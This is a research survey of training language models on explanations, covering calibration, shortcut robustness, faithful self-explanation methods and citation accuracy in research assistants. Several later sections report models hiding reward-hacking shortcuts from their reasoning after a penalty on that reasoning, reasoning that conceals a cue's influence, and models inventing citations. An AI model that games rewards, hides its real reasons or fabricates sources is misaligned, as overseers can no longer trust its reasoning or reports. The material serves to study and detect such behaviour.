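The published formula is missing a minus sign. As printed, it predicts a gain of about 140 points for a model that is already 90% accurate. With the sign restored, it predicts that explanations help when training on labels alone gives an accuracy below about 84%, and hurt above that. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the high correlation is not independent evidence about difficulty, because ΔAcc is calculated by subtracting the label-only accuracy and a model at 90% has little room to improve. The 0.71 is a better guide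 to how much difficulty matters.

### Do ten votes favour models that write explanations?

A model that writes an explanation samples every word, so ten attempts can produce different explanations and different answers. A model that gives only a label samples once, and after training it may put nearly all the probability on one answer, in which case its votes will be nearly unanimous. Measuring confidence by counting votes might therefore make the explaining model look less overconfident simply because its text varies.

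If variety alone were enough to improve calibration, explanations should also have helped the untrained model. They reduced its average ECE only from 0.122 to 0.105 and worsened its calibration on two of the five tasks. This is some evidence that variety alone is not enough, but it is not decisive, because the untrained model was already fairly well calibrated and had less overconfidence to correct.

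On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 51 points while ECE fell from 0.581 to 0.037. If the model trained on labels was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 58 points above its accuracy, and adding explanations can have lowered that confidence by only 4 to 11 points. Nearly all the improvement in ECE came from the model answering correctly more often. A bias from voting matters more where accuracy hardly changes, as in most text classification. The fitted line predicts an improvement of only 0.046 in those cases, and the experiment can't show how much of that is real.

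Ten votes are also a coarse measure of any model's confidence. A model with no preference between two labels would give the winner 6.2 votes on average, so it would appear 62% confident while being right half the time. Zhu and colleagues also don't compare explanations with simpler remedies, such as rescaling an overconfident model's probabilities after training.

### Shortcuts added on purpose

A model can be well calibrated on familiar data while relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) therefore built shortcuts into the training data and removed them from the test data. For CREAK, a dataset of claims to judge true or false, they selected 500 true claims, all longer than the median, and 500 false claims, all shorter, so a model could predict every training label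 from length alone. Other versions used the tense of the first verb, whether the first noun was plural, or which of two clusters a program had sorted the text into.

They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on these examples either with labels alone or with a human explanation before each label. The test had 500 examples with no such pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four shortcuts:

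| Task | No shortcut: labels only | No shortcut: with explanations | Shortcut: labels only | Shortcut: with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences makes sense (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| True or false claims (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Entailment or not (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

Explanations recovered most of the lost accuracy on CREAK and e-SNLI. They also reduced the correlation between the shortcut and the model's answers from 0.54 to 0.23 on CREAK and from 0.49 to 0.18 on e-SNLI. A value of 0 means no correlation, and 1 means that the answers follow the shortcut exactly.

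The result for offensive posts is weaker than Ludan and colleagues report. They give an average correlation of 0.161 after training with explanations, but their figures for the four shortcuts average 0.287, compared with 0.372 for labels alone. (Their average accuracies for this task are also slightly off, so the table above uses averages of the four shortcuts.) Length was the hardest shortcut to remove. When all the offensive posts in the training data were long, guessing would have scored 50%, and the model scored 50.4% after training on labels and 53.4% after training with explanations.

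The benefit also depends on the shortcut being very strong. Ludan and colleagues weakened one of the e-SNLI shortcuts by adding exceptions to the training data, and explanations improved accuracy only when the shortcut's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. If the two labels are equally common and the exceptions are split evenly between them, a correlation of 0.8 means the shortcut gives the right label for 90% of examples. Few shortcuts in real datasets are that reliable. Below that level, the shortcut was less useful to the model, and training it to write explanations slightly lowered its accuracy.

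Explanations helped small models less and hurt them more. Averaged over the tasks, the smallest version of GPT-3 gained 1.8 points from explanations when there was a shortcut, compared with 6.9 for the largest. When there was no shortcut, the smallest version lost 13.2 points.

Training on explanations written by GPT-3 helped nearly as much as training on human ones. GPT-3 was given ten human examples and the correct labels, and the explanations it wrote improved accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. Ludan and colleagues also tried irrelevant explanations, pairing each example with one written for another example with the same label, and this kept about a quarter of the benefit. They suspect that the additional text distracts the model from the shortcut. Another possibility is that stock phrases such as "not all X are Y" still indicate the right label, even when X and Y come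 from the wrong example.

### Shortcuts already in the data

Shortcuts in existing datasets are weaker and more numerous. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, searched SNLI for words that occur unusually often with one label, such as "outside" with entailment. They then collected 333 "hard" test pairs in which such words appear with a different label, so relying on the words gives the wrong answer. They trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give the label and then an e-SNLI explanation.

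The table shows how explanations changed accuracy on the hard pairs, in percentage points. A dash means that the error bars included zero.

| Model | 1,000 training pairs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | – |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | – |
| T5-base | – | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| T5-large | – | – | – |

Explanations helped four of the six models when training data was scarce. With more data the benefit disappeared, and two of the models relied more on the shortcuts than they did when trained without explanations. Both T5 models also did worse at every training set size on HANS, a separate test that detects models that predict entailment from shared words.

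On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the results were mixed and mostly within the margin of error. With 1,000 training questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard items by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the e-SNLI explanations so that they no longer matched their examples, BART-large's 2.0-point gain became a 2.5-point loss.

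The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Ludan and colleagues never used more than 1,000 training examples, and at that size Ross and colleagues also found gains. But GPT-3 was hundreds of times larger than the other models, and the shortcuts in its training data predicted the label perfectly. It also wrote the explanation before the label, just as Wadhwa and colleagues' model wrote its evidence first. Neither study of shortcuts tested the effect of this order separately.

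In both, larger models of the same family generally benefited more. It would be rash to assume the same of the models of 2026, which are far more capable and may have less to gain from learning to reason in writing, since they often do so already before they answer.

### Added sentences

A classifier that reads only a highlight should be able to ignore misleading text outside it. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), using two-part systems like the one Carton and colleagues used, in which the label depends only on the selected words or sentences. At test time they added a sentence that left the correct label unchanged. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review, and "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage supporting the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married.

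Under this kind of attack, models that read the full text lost 11% to 27% of their performance, while models that selected highlights often lost less than 10%. How well the selection worked depended on where the sentence appeared and how it was worded.

Systems trained on human highlights lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than systems that had learned to select text without human help. A plausible reason is that people's highlights in a dataset like FEVER tend to resemble the claim, and so do decoys, the sentences written to deceive. A system that has learned to look for resemblance will select both. Human highlights show which sentences matter in an ordinary passage, but they include no examples of decoys. When Chen and colleagues added decoys to the training data and taught the system not to select them, performance under attack improved by up to 4.9%.

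### Data from another source

A less adversarial test is to train on one dataset and evaluate on another with the same task. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained one classifier on short film reviews and tested it on longer film reviews and on restaurant and product reviews. It trained another on e-SNLI and tested it on the more varied MNLI. As with attention supervision, the loss penalized the model for relying on words that people had not highlighted, but this reliance was measured with gradients instead of attention weights.

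The researchers compared several versions of this penalty. "Absolute error" pushes the importance of each highlighted word towards 1 and of every other word towards 0. "Order" requires only that highlighted words matter more than the rest. The scores below are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Training | Short film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
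|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Order | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |

Highlights made almost no difference on the reviews used for training, which fits the small and inconsistent effects that Kamp and colleagues found. They helped more on unfamiliar data, by up to 9 points on MNLI. Absolute error also improved one kind of reliability, making results on the unfamiliar reviews more consistent between runs.

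However, the gains depend heavily on the penalty. "Order" gave the best result on MNLI but lowered the scores for both kinds of unfamiliar review in the table. A developer who has only the original data would find it hard to choose a penalty, because the scores on that data are so similar. With three runs and such large standard deviations, some of the differences may also be due to chance. A score of 55 is still poor for a task with three labels, so highlights improved the MNLI classifier but did not make it dependable.

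### Explanations as a filter for patent data

An explanation can also affect training without the classifier ever reading or writing it. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, used explanations to decide which training examples to trust. Patent offices sort inventions into hundreds of technical classes, such as H04L for digital communication. A large model, Qwen3-30B, assigned classes to each patent and explained its choice, and a program gave the explanation three scores:

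- **Consistency:** how similar three explanations of the same patent are to one another.
- **Alignment:** how similar the explanation is to the definition of the class. An explanation for H04L that discusses only antennas scores low.
- **Agreement:** how well the explanation supports the class, according to another language model.

The average of the three is the trust score, T. A smaller model then learned to classify patents by minimising

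L = Σ 1[T(x) ≥ τ] · T(x) · loss(x)

The bracket equals 1 if the trust score reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the formula drops examples with doubtful explanations and gives more weight to examples with better ones.

The data consists of about two million American patents in 637 classes. Yoo and colleagues report two F1 scores. Micro-F1 counts every assigned class equally, so common classes dominate it, while macro-F1 gives each class the same weight however rare it is. For a student model with 0.6 billion parameters, the results were:

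| Threshold | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Patents with every class right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.821 | 0.401 | 64.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 | 67.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 | 79.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 | 93.0% |

Strict filtering helped greatly with common classes, but the gain for rare classes almost vanished at the highest threshold. Yoo and colleagues explain that rare classes have few examples and can't lose many. A filter based on a model's explanations is likely to remove whatever is difficult for that model, as with the highlights that Mihaila and colleagues collected.

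The paper's headline 38.7% improvement in macro-F1 comes from comparing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 0.6-billion-parameter baseline. At equal size and the same threshold, macro-F1 rises from 0.401 to 0.404. Another reason for caution is that two of the competing methods have exactly the same F1 scores as two reduced versions of the paper's own method, although the paper describes the procedures differently.

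Alignment with the class definition was the most useful of the three scores. Without it, the share of patents with every class correct fell from 93.0% to 69.5%. Consistency improved the overall result least, which makes sense because a model can repeat the same mistake three times.

Yoo and colleagues also propose showing the trust score to patent examiners as a measure of confidence. Three annotators with experience of patent examination rated 1,000 explanations, and their ratings correlated with the trust scores at 0.685. But they rated the quality of the explanations, not whether the classes were correct. A trust score of 0.9 would be a calibrated confidence only if about 90% of such classifications were right, and the study doesn't measure this. The score also describes the large model's explanation, while the examiner would see the small model's prediction. Scoring a new patent would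 mean running the large model and its judge again, which is the computation the small model was supposed to avoid.

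## Can models be trained to explain their own predictions faithfully?

Training on explanations also changes the explanations a model gives, but human-written explanations are limited as training data because they justify labels rather than describe how a model reached them. Suppose a classifier labels the race-dog pair a contradiction because most hypotheses containing "yard" in its training data were contradictions. A faithful explanation would mention this pattern, but no annotator would, so the classifier learns to write about race tracks and yards instead. More training of this kind can make the explanation more persuasive without making it more faithful.

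### Supervised attention makes highlights more plausible

Attention supervision has the same limit. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two versions of a small neural network on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. Both weighted the sentences of a review and classified the weighted sum. One learned its weights from human highlights and the other from the labels alone. The version trained with highlights was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 88.5% on 200 test reviews.

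For the 166 reviews that both versions classified correctly, crowd workers compared the three sentences each version had weighted most and judged which set better supported the label. They preferred the supervised version's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised version's for 20%, and rated the two sets equal for the rest. The unsupervised version often gave high weight to plot summary. For one positive review, its top sentence was about the limits of New York society, while the supervised version's top sentence called the performances "absolutely breathtaking".

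The workers knew the label but not how either version had reached it, so their votes measure plausibility. If the unsupervised version relied on the plot summary, its odd highlights were the ones that would have alerted a developer to this.

When both versions misclassified a review, the supervised version's highlights tended to support the wrong label, while the other version's more often supported the right one. Strout and colleagues call this comparison too small to be conclusive, and their accuracy figures imply that it covered only nine reviews. The result is also ambiguous, because highlights that support a wrong label could mislead a reader but could still be faithful if the highlighted sentences caused the mistake.

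*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit the choice between plausible and faithful explanations. Earlier research had found that one can often change a model's attention weights without changing its prediction. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a chance to select weights that people find plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt that those weights explain the prediction.

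Human highlights brought the attention weights closer to people's choices on e-SNLI, HateXplain and a set of restaurant reviews, though accuracy fell somewhat on e-SNLI. On the restaurant reviews, a simple rule that favoured nouns, verbs and adjectives, and gave more weight to those that annotators marked often, could bring the weights even closer. The rule used no information about how the classifier worked, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness. They also doubt that their method suits today's language models, because agreement fell as they added layers to their small networks and preliminary tests on models like BERT were unpromising.

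### Explanations built from words that change the prediction

Deleting words, a common way to test whether a highlight is faithful, can also show which words a model should name. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used this to build training examples in December 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. The model labels a text. For example, it labels "I hate waking up early" negative.
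2. A program blanks out one word at a time and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls.
3. The word with the largest fall becomes the basis of the explanation.
4. The model trains on its own prediction followed by that explanation.

The fall in the label's probability when a word is blanked out is the comprehensiveness score of a highlight containing only that word. In a hypothetical example, if blanking out "hate" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, the score would be 0.55. The explanation could then have one of three styles. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it repeats the sentence with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word to reverse the label, as in "I love waking up early".

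Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples per run. They mixed in 10,000 examples of general instructions so that the model would keep its other abilities. To test an explanation, they made the edit it implied and checked whether the model's label changed. The table shows how often it did for the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, before and after training:

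| Style | Sentiment of tweets | SNLI | Topic of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both model sizes, 15 of 18 scores rose and three fell. Training instead on the tasks' correct labels lowered 12 of the 18, so practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains.

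The scores are low partly because the test counts an explanation as unfaithful whenever a prediction rests on several words and blanking out any one of them leaves the label unchanged. Blanking out the most influential word changed the larger model's label for only 30% of the tweets that Doi and colleagues checked. With only two labels, no other single word could do better, so a perfectly faithful model would have scored about 0.30 for naming one word. The trained model scored 0.255, which is most of what was possible.

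The improvement carried over between styles of explanation. A model trained only to name influential words also became better at blanking them out and replacing them, which suggests that it had learned more than an output format. Transfer to new tasks appeared in only one style. When the models could name as many words as they liked, the larger one's attribution score for tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435. That figure is harder to interpret, because a longer list of words is more likely to change the label regardless of why the model made the prediction. Doi and colleagues recognise this problem and also compare explanations with equal numbers of words.

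A list of influential words explains only part of a prediction. It doesn't show how a word such as "hate" affected the label, and it can't include influences outside the text, such as the model's general bias toward one label.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Chain-of-thought reasoning can mention such things. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question. Their method, published in February 2026, turns the idea behind simulatability scores into a training signal. In its main form it works as follows:

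1. A program adds a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion or a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue. It then predicts the answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
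4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more probable and the unfaithful reasoning less so. The process then repeats for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss for each question x is

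L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here r⁺ is a faithful piece of reasoning and y⁺ is its answer, while r⁻ and y⁻ are an unfaithful pair. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with showing it the answer alone. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so encouraging faithful examples counts for more than discouraging unfaithful ones.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. This cue changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no". After training, the model first argues in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then says it will "align with your perspective" and answers "no". Hase and Potts write that the reasoning before training didn't mention the user's opinion, but in the version they print,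 the model notes the opinion and then argues that the offence was minor, as if the opinion had made no difference. To show the simulator what to expect, the reasoning has to acknowledge the cue's influence as well as mention the cue.

The training doesn't make the model less deferential. Its purpose is only to make the deference visible.

To score the results, Hase and Potts combine two rates. Recall is the share of cases in which the cue changed the answer and the simulator noticed. Specificity is the share of cases in which the cue had no effect and the simulator raised no false alarm. The score is their geometric mean:

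G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

A simulator that always reported influence, or never did, would score zero. The main results are for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with two answer options per question. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | SNLI, recall | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | MMLU, cues for an answer, G-mean | 34% | 72% |
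| Qwen3 235B | MMLU, cues against an answer, G-mean | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | MMLU, cues absent from training, G-mean | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU, cues absent from training, G-mean | 35% | 61% |

A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well before training as after it, so the change came from the reasoning. Instructions describing the test helped Qwen3 235B somewhat, but training beat the best instructions by 25 points. A smaller gpt-oss model trained on MMLU also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including the medical exam questions in MedQA. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

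Rewriting was also more effective than reinforcement learning alone, in which the model generates several pieces of reasoning and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, instead of more than ten. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged, so faithful reasoning doesn't have to be longer.

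The method failed most clearly on cues against an answer, such as a fake programming comment marking an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3 235B's answers nearly as often as the others did, but training on them barely helped. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' known difficulties with negation.

For more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the method improved the simulator's accuracy by only about two points, and not at all on MMLU. Training on cues didn't help with these questions, or vice versa.

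On two of the four datasets where accuracy improved, everyday moral questions and law questions, the model's answers had become easier to predict even for a simulator that never saw the reasoning, so the reasoning did not cause the improvement. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation of how this can happen. They treat faithful self-description as consistency between what a model writes about itself and what it does, and training can create that consistency by changing either one. A model that always chose option A and explained that it prefers option A would be perfectly consistent but useless, so they recommend training for consistency and good answers together.

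### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues published a simpler reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a phrase into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions a phrase that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

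This extends the older inserted-word test, which checks only the insertions that changed the answer. The reward also covers insertions that didn't change the answer, so a model can't succeed by mentioning everything.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on familiar tasks and 0.691 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that the models had not trained on.

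A model would get such a score (a correlation of 0.68) if 50 of 100 inserted phrases changed its answer and it mentioned 42 of those 50, along with 8 of the others. But 16 of its 100 explanations would be wrong about the phrase. So if about half of the phrases change the answer and about half are mentioned, the best results leave roughly one explanation in six unfaithful by this test.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer, and the correlation with the truth rose above 0.66. But when those models explained their answers, they still rarely mentioned the phrases they could identify. A model may therefore have usable information about an influence that its explanation omits.

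Transfer between kinds of phrase was weak. Llama improved somewhat on statements of a user's opinion after training only on random insertions, but training on opinion statements didn't improve it on random insertions. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. They also checked whether the models were exploiting the reward by shortening their explanations or copying the question, and concluded that they were not. Those checks don't cover reasoning like that in the doughnut example, which mentions the user's opinion but treats it as irrelevant.

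### Penalising what a model writes

Rewarding a model for disclosure can make its reasoning more informative, and penalizing disclosure can make it less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

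Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

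If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, the number of undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number the model disclosed fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure measures how often certain words appeared, so it greatly overstates even the fall in disclosure.

The evidence comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards and didn't use for any product. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause.

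The penalty applied only to shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could arise with explanation datasets. If raters mark down an explanation such as "I chose this answer because you suggested it", and a developer trains on their ratings, the model learns to give a more respectable reason but may still follow suggestions just as often.

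Counterfactual Simulation Training also discourages some reasoning, but it targets reasoning that hides an influence the researchers have observed. Comparing the reasoning with the model's behaviour provides a safeguard, but only for influences that someone has thought to test. Hase and Potts didn't combine their method with training for correct answers, so their results don't show whether the model would still disclose these influences after a later training stage that penalises shortcuts.

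Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not prevent training from distorting it. In toy experiments reported in the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated also removed mentions of the cheating from its reasoning. A developer who trains only the explanations that users see could therefore make the model's reasoning less informative too.

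### Self-explanations as audit evidence

An auditor who wants to know whether outside opinions sway a model could insert some and read the reasoning. Suppose an opinion changes the answer in 200 of 1,000 cases. The table applies the SNLI recall figures for gpt-oss-120b to this invented audit, with a false alarm rate of 3% both before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
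| Changed answers that the reasoning reveals | 24 of 200 | 174 of 200 |
| False alarms | 24 of 800 | 24 of 800 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 88% |
| Share of unflagged answers that the opinion changed | 18% | 3% |

Before training, an auditor learns almost nothing from reasoning that raises no alarm, because the risk falls only from 20% to 18%. After training, the absence of an alarm is real evidence that the opinion didn't matter, and an alarm is much more trustworthy than before.

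These figures hold only for influences similar to those used in training. The auditor couldn't extend them to cues against an answer, and there is no evidence that they apply to shortcuts nobody inserted, such as the words in SNLI that occur mostly with one label. A developer could also train on the cues an auditor is known to use, so the auditor should keep some cues secret and check the reasoning against how the model's answers actually change.

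An auditor can make the best use of a model's explanation of a single prediction by testing it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question about statins and atrial fibrillation, and cites the rates of 16% and 33%. The auditor can swap the two figures, along with any words that describe them, and ask again. If the answer is still "yes", those results did not determine it in the way the explanation implied. If it changes to "no", the results mattered, although the model may also have relied on something the explanation left out. Neither outcome shows whether the study was sound or whether "yes" is the right label.

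A successful test also reveals little about the computation inside the model, because all three training methods compare explanations only with outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, which is a harder task. It also tests whether a model can explain itself better than another model trained to explain it, which would be evidence that the first model has access to its own workings.

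The auditor also needs to know how the developer trained the model. After a penalty like the one in Google's run, a model might admit to fewer shortcuts because it takes fewer or because it admits to fewer of the ones it takes. The only way to tell is to inspect its solutions.

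## Do explanations and citations help people catch wrong answers?

An auditor can alter a question and ask it again, but most language model users see a single answer. They will catch a mistake only if they know the subject, notice something odd in the text, or look the facts up. Explanations and citations are supposed to make mistakes easier to catch, but whether they do depends on how good the citations are and how people use them.

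### Checking an answer statement by statement

Researchers check a long answer by splitting it into statements, linking each one to a source passage, and testing whether the passage supports it. The sentence "Atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not" becomes two statements, because a passage could support one percentage and not the other.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores for citations. Among statements that need a citation, citation recall is the share supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are not redundant. Citation F1 combines the two the same way token F1 does for highlights.

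Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, illustrate a similar method with an answer of seven statements that lists five sources:

| Statement | Sources cited | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | no, and neither does any other listed source |
| 4 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | yes |
| 6 | 4 | no, but another listed source does |
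| 7 | none | – |

Four of the seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Ten pairs of a statement and a listed source have a source that supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it. The answer cites four of these, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10.

Citation accuracy is close to precision, but thoroughness is stricter than recall. Asai and colleagues' definition of recall requires only one good source per statement, so recall would be 4/6 if the seventh statement needs no citation. Thoroughness also requires the other sources that support the same statement. Highlights can likewise be sufficient without being comprehensive, and a reader needs only a sufficient citation to check a statement.

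The third statement would mislead a reader into trusting a claim that may be invented. The list does contain support for the sixth, but the statement's link doesn't lead to it, so a reader who follows the link may wrongly reject the statement.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used these scores to evaluate public products, as they stood on August 27, 2025, on 303 questions, 168 of them on debated topics. The table shows the "deep research" modes, which search the web at length before writing a report, and the comparable mode of Microsoft's Copilot. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

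| System | Statements per answer | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 did best by far, but its answers averaged nearly 200 citations each, or 1.4 per statement. At 79% accuracy, about 40 of the citations in each answer would lead to a source that doesn't support the statement.

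The figures are rough, partly because a language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated with people's at only 0.62. Gemini's accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text, ten points lower than in its table. GPT-5's scores for relevant statements, necessary sources and thoroughness are all exactly 87.5%, an odd coincidence for three different ratios. The companies have since released newer models.

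### SciFact and PubMedQA with citations

ScholarQABench, the benchmark that Asai and colleagues introduced with their OpenScholar system, adapts two labelled datasets so that answers need citations. It takes 208 claims from SciFact, labelled as supported or refuted, and 843 yes/no questions from PubMedQA, and removes the abstract that came with each. A system has to search a large collection of open-access papers, choose the label, and cite by number the passages it used. The label and the citations receive separate scores. The citation score doesn't depend on the text that SciFact's annotators highlighted, so a system can score well by citing a paper they never saw.

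A SciFact label records what one abstract shows about a claim, but ScholarQABench removes the abstract and treats the label as showing whether the claim is true. When one abstract supports a claim and another opposes it, as with the lopinavir/ritonavir claim, a system could cite real evidence accurately and still be marked wrong.

The table compares results from 2024 with those in *Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new reranker. A reranker is a program that sorts search results before the language model reads them. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

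| System | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA citation F1 | SciFact accuracy | SciFact citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search (2024) | 65.8 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o (2024) | 74.8 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 56.5 |
| OpenScholar 8B (2024) | 76.4 | 68.9 | 76.0 | 43.6 |
| OpenScholar 8B, evidence added (2026) | 83.3 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 54.0 |
| The same with the new reranker (2026) | 84.7 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 55.1 |

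"Evidence added" means that Dou and colleagues added the correct passages to the search results whenever the search had missed them. This is reasonable for testing rerankers, but real users don't get the missing passages added for them. On PubMedQA, most of the apparent progress since 2024 was already present without the new reranker, so it probably comes from the easier setting.

In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy on SciFact (88.9%) and an accuracy of 77.5% on PubMedQA. Their system searches a local database of about 12 million academic records.

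A model can label a claim correctly without citing good evidence for it. GPT-4o labelled 77.8% of SciFact's claims correctly but gave no usable citations, and Asai and colleagues found that it invented 78–90% of the papers it cited. In Dou and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose reranker led to more correct SciFact labels than OpenScholar's own reranker (81.7% compared with 76.9%) but worse citations (a score of 50.2 compared with 54.0).

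The other questions in ScholarQABench have no labels, and answering most of them requires several papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) reports citation F1 scores of 58.7 for computer science questions and 61.4 for a set covering several fields. In *SciAtlas*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) linked OpenScholar's passages using the relations between the papers they came from. This raised citation quality from 49.7 to 56.2 in biomedicine and from 39.4 to 47.4 in neuroscience. On PubMedQA and SciFact, where one paper usually contains the evidence, the links made little difference to accuracy.

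Separate averages don't show how often a system gets everything right for the same question. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question as a full success only if the system finds the right papers, locates the evidence in them and answers correctly. To locate evidence, the system must give the page and, for a table or figure, its number. The full-success rule extends SciFact's rule that a sentence earns credit only with the right label.

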